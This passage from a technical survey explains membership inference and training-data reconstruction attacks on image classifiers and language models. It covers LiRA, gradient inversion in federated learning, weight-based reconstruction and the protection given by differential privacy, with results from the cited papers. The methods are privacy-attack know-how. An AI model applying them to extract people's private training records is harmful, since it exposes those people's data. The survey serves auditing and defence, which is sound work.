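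LiRA's ranking of the records was more stable. When all 50,000 images were ranked by how strongly the likelihood ratios separated members from non-members, the rankings from two sets had an average rank correlation of 0.83. Images that dropped out of the top 1 percent usually landed just below it. An auditor can therefore say with some confidence which records are at higher risk, but has much weaker grounds for saying that a particular record was in the training data.

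### Language models

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is too expensive for almost anyone, so researchers long relied on weaker tests without shadow models. Some of these reached an AUC of about 0.8, but they used texts written after the model's training as non-members, so they may only have learned to tell two collections apart, as may the test by Chen and colleagues on distilled images. In controlled comparisons, such tests often did barely better than guessing.

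In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 to find out how well a strong membership test can work. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on ordinary web text. In the main experiments, each model went through its training text once, as is common in large training runs, and LiRA used 128 shadow models.

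| Weights in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The test's AUC was better than chance at every model size but never reached 0.7. More shadow models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 shadow models raised the AUC by only 0.2 percent for a model with 140 million weights. The test worked better on larger models when the amount of training text stayed fixed, but there was no consistent trend when the amount of text grew with the model.

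Repeating the training texts made a much bigger difference. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-weight model on about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two, and was close to 1 after 13. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect than those used early, and longer texts were often easier to detect than short ones. A company that fine-tunes a model on a small collection for many epochs therefore faces a greater risk than the table shows.

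LiRA was often wrong even about its highest-scoring texts. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members of the 140-million-weight model's training data, 713 were members. Half of all candidate texts were members, so a member was only about 2.5 times as likely as a non-member to score this high. If one candidate in a hundred had been a member, only about 2.4 percent of texts with such scores would have been members.

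LiRA's result for a single text also varied between target models. Hayes and colleagues tested about 17 million texts, each against an average of 64 targets that had trained on it. On average, LiRA had a 54 percent probability of recognizing a text as a member, close to chance. For a typical text, this probability had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the targets, enough to put many texts above 50 percent for some targets and below it for others. The targets differed in their other training texts and data order.

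Neither Hayes and colleagues nor Jebreel and Sánchez kept one target fixed while changing only the seeds of the shadow models, so their results show how unstable the whole procedure is but not how much of the instability comes from the shadow models. An auditor with a single target can measure that part by training a second set of shadow models with new seeds and seeing which verdicts change.

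## Reconstructing training data from a model's weights

Reconstruction tries to recover training records that the auditor has never seen, usually from the target model's weights, whereas a membership test can only check a record the auditor already has. Some reconstruction methods require the initialization and nearly all of the training data. Others need only the weights before and after training, and a few work from the final weights alone.

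### One missing record

Suppose a company trains a model on four salaries, and the model predicts the same number for everyone. If training minimizes the squared error, that number is the average salary. Anyone who knows that the average is 30 and that three of the salaries are 20, 25 and 35 can work out that the fourth is 40.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proves that an attacker who knows every training record but one can recover the missing record from a linear or logistic regression model. At the minimum of the loss, the records' gradients add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient must cancel the sum of the others. If the model includes a constant term, this determines the record exactly, even if the model has not overfitted. The initialization doesn't matter, because these models have only one minimum and every complete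 training run ends there.

Neural networks have many minima, so Balle and colleagues trained thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus one image of the attacker's own. They then trained another network, the reconstructor, to output that extra image when given a shadow model's weights. They gave the reconstructor the target model's weights and compared its output with the actual missing record.

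The targets were small classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the average squared error per pixel over 1,000 missing images. The first row is a baseline, the error of the most similar image the attacker already had.

| Image compared with the missing one | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
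| Reconstruction, initialization known | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction, initialization unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

When the attacker knew the initialization, the reconstructions were much closer to the missing images than anything the attacker already had, so they must contain information from the target. The reconstructions were worse than an image from the attacker's own collection when the initialization was unknown. Training 500 shadow models with different initializations for each extra image didn't help.

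A simpler test suggests that the problem is fundamental. Balle and colleagues trained 1,000 digit classifiers with a particular image and 1,000 without it, then compared their losses on that image. The two groups of losses didn't overlap when all the models shared an initialization, but they overlapped almost completely when the initializations were random. Neuron matching restored the membership tests of Cretu and colleagues, but it can't separate these losses, because reordering a model's neurons doesn't change its loss. These classifiers had hardly overfitted, so the effect of a single image may be easier to see in other models.

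An attacker might know the initialization if the developer published the seed, or if the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. The second case is more common but harder. When the known starting point was a digit classifier already over 92 percent accurate, reconstructions were worse than from a random starting point, probably because such a model changes less when trained on new images.

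The other training choices mattered less. The attacker's extra images could come from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. Not knowing the data order did little harm at low learning rates but hurt reconstruction at high ones. The attacker didn't need the weights either, since a reconstructor given only the target's logits on a few hundred images still beat the baseline. However, reconstruction failed on CIFAR-10 when the target used ReLU neurons. In such networks, the missing image left more than 60 percent of the weights unchanged.

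When this method fails, the result may still look like a success. A network trained to minimize squared error tends to output a blurred average when its input contains no information about the target. For photographs, Balle and colleagues also rewarded the reconstructor for producing sharp images, so even a sharp result is not evidence of success.

### Why several training steps differ from one large one

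If an attacker knows the weights before and after training, the difference between them is the sum of all the training steps. Each step changes the weights and therefore the next gradient, so this sum generally differs from one large step from the starting weights. This makes recovering the training data much harder than recovering it from a single gradient.

The two-weight network that multiplies its input by a and then by b shows the difference. It starts with a = 1 and b = 0 and trains on one record, with input x = 1 and correct output 2. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5.

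| Step | Weights before | Output | Slope for a | Slope for b | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | (1.5, 1.5) |

The total change is (0.5, 1.5). An attacker who knows the correct output but not the input x might try to explain this change using only the gradient at the start. Because b starts at zero, the slope for a is zero for every input, so no record could explain the change in a. The slope for b is −2x, and two such steps would change b by 2x. Setting this equal to 1.5 gives x = 0.75, which is wrong.

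The attacker can instead try different inputs and carry out both steps for each. An input of 0.75 would change the weights by about (0.40, 1.29), which doesn't match. Only x = 1 gives (0.5, 1.5).

An attacker can also do well without repeating the training, by searching for the input together with a suitable point on the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. A quarter of the way along this line, at (1.125, 0.375), the gradient for x = 1 has exactly the same direction as the total change in the weights.

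### Updates in federated learning

This situation arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends the current weights to each participant. The participant trains the model on private data for some steps and returns the new weights. The server then has the weights from before and after each participant's training, but not the weights in between.

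Several attacks use the shortcut. One looks for a single point on the straight line between the two sets of weights, and another allows the point to lie on a curve. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, average the gradients at seven points on a curve. They compared these methods on small convolutional networks that participants had trained on CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the quality of the reconstructed images in decibels, where 20 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10 percent of the full range and 26 to 5 percent.

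| Where the attack takes the gradient | 100 training steps | 250 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the starting weights | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| At one point on the straight line | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| At one point on a curve | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| Average of seven points on a curve | 26.5 | 23.2 |

Every method did worse after more steps, and averaging helped most on the longer path. In the example with two weights, one point had exactly the right direction, but a network with many weights may have no such point. Ghosh and Bhattacharya checked this using the real images and the real weights at every step. The best single gradient differed from the average direction of training by 0.024 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250 (measured as 1 minus the cosine). Averaging over two points on a fitted curve reduced the difference to 0.008 and 0.014. The comparison favors the curve, because its shape has as many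 adjustable numbers as the network has weights, and the researchers fitted it to the same direction they tested it on.

A close match between the simulated and real updates doesn't prove that the reconstruction is good. The single-point curve method also learns a scaling factor for each weight, which gives it another way to improve the match. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya ran it seven times as long on the 250-step updates, the reported match kept improving. Without the scaling factors, however, the mismatch had grown from 0.015 to 0.023, and the images had become slightly worse.

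### Repeating the training with candidate images

*Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimuDy, a method that repeats the whole training process. SimuDy starts with images of random noise and trains a copy of the network on them from the known starting weights. It then adjusts the images so that the copy's weights change in the same direction as the target's did, and repeats this thousands of times. This resembles trajectory matching, but the aim is to recover the real images rather than compress them. SimuDy also favors smooth images, in which neighboring pixels have similar values.

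Repeating the steps matters most in deep networks, where gradients change a lot during training. Tian, Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between an image's gradients at different times was 0.91 to 0.95 in two-layer fully connected networks but only 0.60 in a ResNet-18. An earlier method by Loo and colleagues combines gradients from only the initial and final weights, so it works much worse on a ResNet.

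The targets in the main experiments were ResNet-18 classifiers fine-tuned on very few CIFAR-10 images. The researchers measured success by SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Average SSIM, SimuDy | Average SSIM, Loo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | not given |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 120 | 0.12 | failed |

Tian, Liu and colleagues count about 80 of the 120 images as reconstructed, although an average of 0.12 means the copies are far from faithful. Larger training sets are difficult because the computer has to keep every simulated step in memory. But an attacker doesn't need the exact training settings. When the guessed batch size was wrong, the results were about as good once the learning rate was adjusted to compensate.

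SimuDy can fail when it uses fewer candidate images than the network was trained on. When the researchers used 20 candidates for a network trained on 40 images, the mismatch between the weight changes stayed around 0.2, compared with below 0.1 for good reconstructions. One image looked like a blend of two frogs from the training set. With 60 candidates, the mismatch fell to 0.08, and the 20 extra images became odd pictures that had little influence on the weights. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set is therefore better off overestimating it.

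A reconstruction can get the main object right but the background wrong. When the search started from photographs supplied by the attacker instead of from noise, the backgrounds still resembled those photographs. One reconstructed cat had too bright a background because the search had started from a picture of a white dog. The classifier's output depends little on backgrounds, so its weights contain little information about them.

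Loo and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, the initial and final weights determine the entire training set. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for finite networks in which only the output layer is trained and the attacker knows the random first layer. If the network is wide enough, every training record has a reconstruction that is closer to it than any two training records are to each other. For 100 records the size of MNIST digits, all with equal influence, the paper's formula requires more than 10¹⁴ neurons if its unknown constants are set to 1. That width is sufficient but may not be necessary. The paper also shows that the required width falls if the data vary in only a few directions.

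### Language models with a public base

These methods adjust candidate images a little at a time, which can't be done with text because words are discrete. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore select existing texts instead of creating new ones. They assume the developer has published a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not the fine-tuning data. Their method searches a public collection for a set of texts that, when trained on together, would move the base model's weights toward the fine-tuned ones.

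In one experiment, the target models were GPT-2 models fine-tuned to classify texts. The method chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the fine-tuning data, and the target model labeled them. The researchers then trained new models on these labeled passages.

| Task | 1,000 random texts | 1,000 selected texts | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
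| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The method finds a substitute for the training data rather than recovering the data itself. The selected texts were clearly more useful than random ones but hardly more similar to the real data. For news topics, a measure of the distance in meaning between two collections fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, while a selection made up entirely of real fine-tuning examples would have scored 0.685.

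The method selects from real texts, so its output always looks authentic, even when none of it was used in training, and an auditor can't recognize a failure by reading it. Morris and colleagues mixed the real fine-tuning data into the public collection, and as the share of that data grew, the selected texts became more useful and more similar to it. The method may therefore help locate training records that are already public.

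Weights can also reveal general facts about the training data without revealing individual records. *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of the data came from each domain, with an average error of 0.046 for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small.

### Final weights alone

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, reconstruct training records without the starting weights or any known records. They use a theorem about where gradient descent leads if training continues long after the network has classified every training record correctly. The theorem covers two-class classifiers with ReLU neurons. The network must also be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. This excludes networks with skip connections or with biases outside the first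 layer.

Label the two classes +1 and −1, and let f(θ; x) be the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The weights keep growing during training, but their direction settles down. With infinitely small training steps, it approaches a solution of the following problem: find the smallest weights for which y·f(θ; x) is at least 1 for every training record x with label y. More precisely, it approaches a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any well-behaved minimum must satisfy. There has to be a number λᵢ for each training record such that:

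1. θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights
2. yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every record
3. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every record
4. λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) = 1

Condition 1 makes reconstruction possible because it makes the final weights a weighted sum of the training records' gradients. Haim and colleagues search for images and numbers λᵢ that satisfy conditions 1 and 3, and require the pixel values to stay in the normal range. They can't use the other two conditions because they don't know how far the target's weights have grown. All the gradients come from the target itself, so differences between separate training runs don't matter.

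Under condition 4, records that the network classifies with more than the minimum score have λᵢ = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. The method can therefore recover only records on the margin, meaning those with exactly the minimum score.

The main experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. One network was trained to tell animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to tell odd from even digits on 500 MNIST images. The method produced noisy but recognizable copies of dozens of training images from each network. The good copies were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. The method also worked on a network with biases in every layer, which the theorem doesn't cover, but convolutional networks were harder.

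The training of these networks was unusual in that it lasted a million passes through the data and started the first layer with very small weights, which greatly improved the reconstructions. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder. The results therefore show that weights can contain whole training images, but they provide little evidence about a large classifier trained in the usual way on a million photographs.

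### Different datasets that fit the same weights

The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, and 500 color images of 32 × 32 pixels have about 1.5 million values. Condition 1 gives one equation per weight, so there are more equations than unknowns. Images other than the real ones might still satisfy the equations, because equations can repeat the same information.

A linear classifier with output θ·x is the simplest example. Its gradient is the record x itself. Suppose the final weights are (1, 0). All of these datasets, with every record in class +1, satisfy all four conditions:

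| Records | λ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | ½ each |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 100) and (1, −100) | ½ each |

In each case the weighted sum is (1, 0) and every record has a score of exactly 1, so nothing in the weights shows which dataset is the real one.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same thing happens in two-layer ReLU networks. As long as the same neurons are active, the gradient changes linearly with the input. Two records with the same label and the same active neurons can therefore be merged into a weighted average, and one record can be split into two on opposite sides of it. The new records satisfy condition 1 just as well.

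A split record normally has to stay close to the original, because moving it too far would switch neurons on or off. But if the training records leave some direction unused, a split record can move any distance in that direction. In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the edge are black in every image. At an exact KKT point, the weights attached to those pixels are zero, so changing the pixels doesn't affect any neuron. Refael and colleagues prove that in such cases, datasets arbitrarily far from the real one can satisfy all four conditions.

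Their experiments show that a search can reach these false solutions. They trained a network on 500 artificial records that all had length 1, and started the search from candidates of various lengths. Every search matched the conditions about equally well, but the further the starting length was from 1, the worse the reconstructions were. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images without telling the attacker. A shift of 0.5 left only vague traces of a few images in the reconstructions, and a shift of 5 left none. Many of the failed reconstructions looked like averages of several training images.

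A failed reconstruction can also look convincing. Refael and colleagues cite work by Runkel and colleagues in which different starting points led to plausible images that were not in the training data.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstruction, while Refael and colleagues prove that as training brings a network closer to the KKT conditions, a record can be split further without violating them. These results can both be true because the proof shows that more false solutions exist, not that a search will find them. The proof also doesn't account for prior knowledge. Haim and colleagues knew the range of the pixel values, which rules out the most distant alternatives and gives the search a good starting point.

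Other kinds of neurons can make the data unique. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, study two-layer networks whose neurons raise their total input to a fixed power:

| Power | What the conditions determine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only a weighted sum of the records |
| 2 | Only a weighted sum of products of pairs of values in each record |
| 3 or more | In almost all cases, every record on the margin, if the network is wide enough |

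The last result also assumes that the records have length 1 and that none is a weighted sum of the others. It requires a wide network. With third powers and 784-pixel images, the formula of Shen and colleagues gives at least 307,720 neurons. A ReLU network falls between these cases. While the same neurons stay on, it behaves like the first row, and only differences in which neurons are on can distinguish the records.

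### Telling recovery from a good guess

A reconstruction combines information from the weights with the attacker's assumptions about the data. These assumptions may be as simple as a range of pixel values or as detailed as a network that has learned what photographs look like. A sharp, natural image may come entirely from the assumptions, so an auditor has to measure what the weights added.

The baseline of Balle and colleagues is a good first check. If the attacker already had a record as close to the real one as the reconstruction is, the reconstruction isn't evidence of a leak. An auditor who works for the target model's owner can go further by training a second model without the record in question and running the same method on it. If the result resembles the record just as much, the resemblance didn't come from the target.

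Haim and colleagues generated about 100,000 candidate images per network in 100 searches and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. This is a fair way to show that the information is in the weights. But a real attacker wouldn't have the training images and would have to find the few dozen good candidates without them.

Among so many candidates, some will also resemble a training image by chance. To correct for this, the auditor can set aside as many records from the same source as the training set contains, then find each reconstruction's nearest neighbor in the two sets combined. If the weights revealed nothing, about half of the nearest neighbors would be training records. With 40 independent reconstructions, 30 or more would be closest to a training record by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time. The auditor should first remove duplicate reconstructions,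 because copies of the same image aren't independent evidence.

An outsider without the training data can't do any of this, but they can repeat the search from different starting points and distrust whatever changes, such as the background behind the cat. Agreement between the searches is weaker evidence, because they all rely on the same assumptions. They could also run a membership test on the reconstructed record, but a positive result would be only as reliable as such tests are.

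### What privacy-preserving training guarantees

Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their data by secretly shifting all the pixel values, but they acknowledge that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on keeping such secrets. During training, the program limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible models, the training method M must satisfy

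P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε and δ are numbers that the developer chooses, with δ very small or zero. If ε is small, every possible model is almost as likely with a given record as without it. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows all the other records, the architecture and the initialization, as long as the noise stays secret.

Balle and colleagues derive a limit on reconstruction from this. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the record closely enough without seeing the model. If δ is zero, seeing the model can raise that chance to at most κ·e^ε.

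| Chance without the model | Limit with ε = 1 | Limit with ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | none |

The guarantee therefore limits only what the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. If an attacker has already narrowed the record down to two equally likely candidates, the chance of picking the right one is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent for ε = 1.

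Recovering a whole image is much harder than choosing between two candidates, so weaker privacy settings can be enough to prevent it. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record of 784 numbers has a length of at most 1, and counts any guess within a distance of 0.5 as a success. Without the model, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Even with ε = 100, which is normally considered no protection at all, the model raises that limit only to about 10⁻¹⁹³. Real attackers know more, for example that the record is a picture of a digit, so their chances are higher.

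In experiments by Balle and colleagues, privacy settings too weak to rule out membership inference still prevented reconstruction, with almost no loss of accuracy. At the strictest settings, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong.

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a person contributed five records to the training data, the inequality has to be applied five times, and with δ = 0 the factor e^ε becomes e^(5ε). For ε = 1, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 148.
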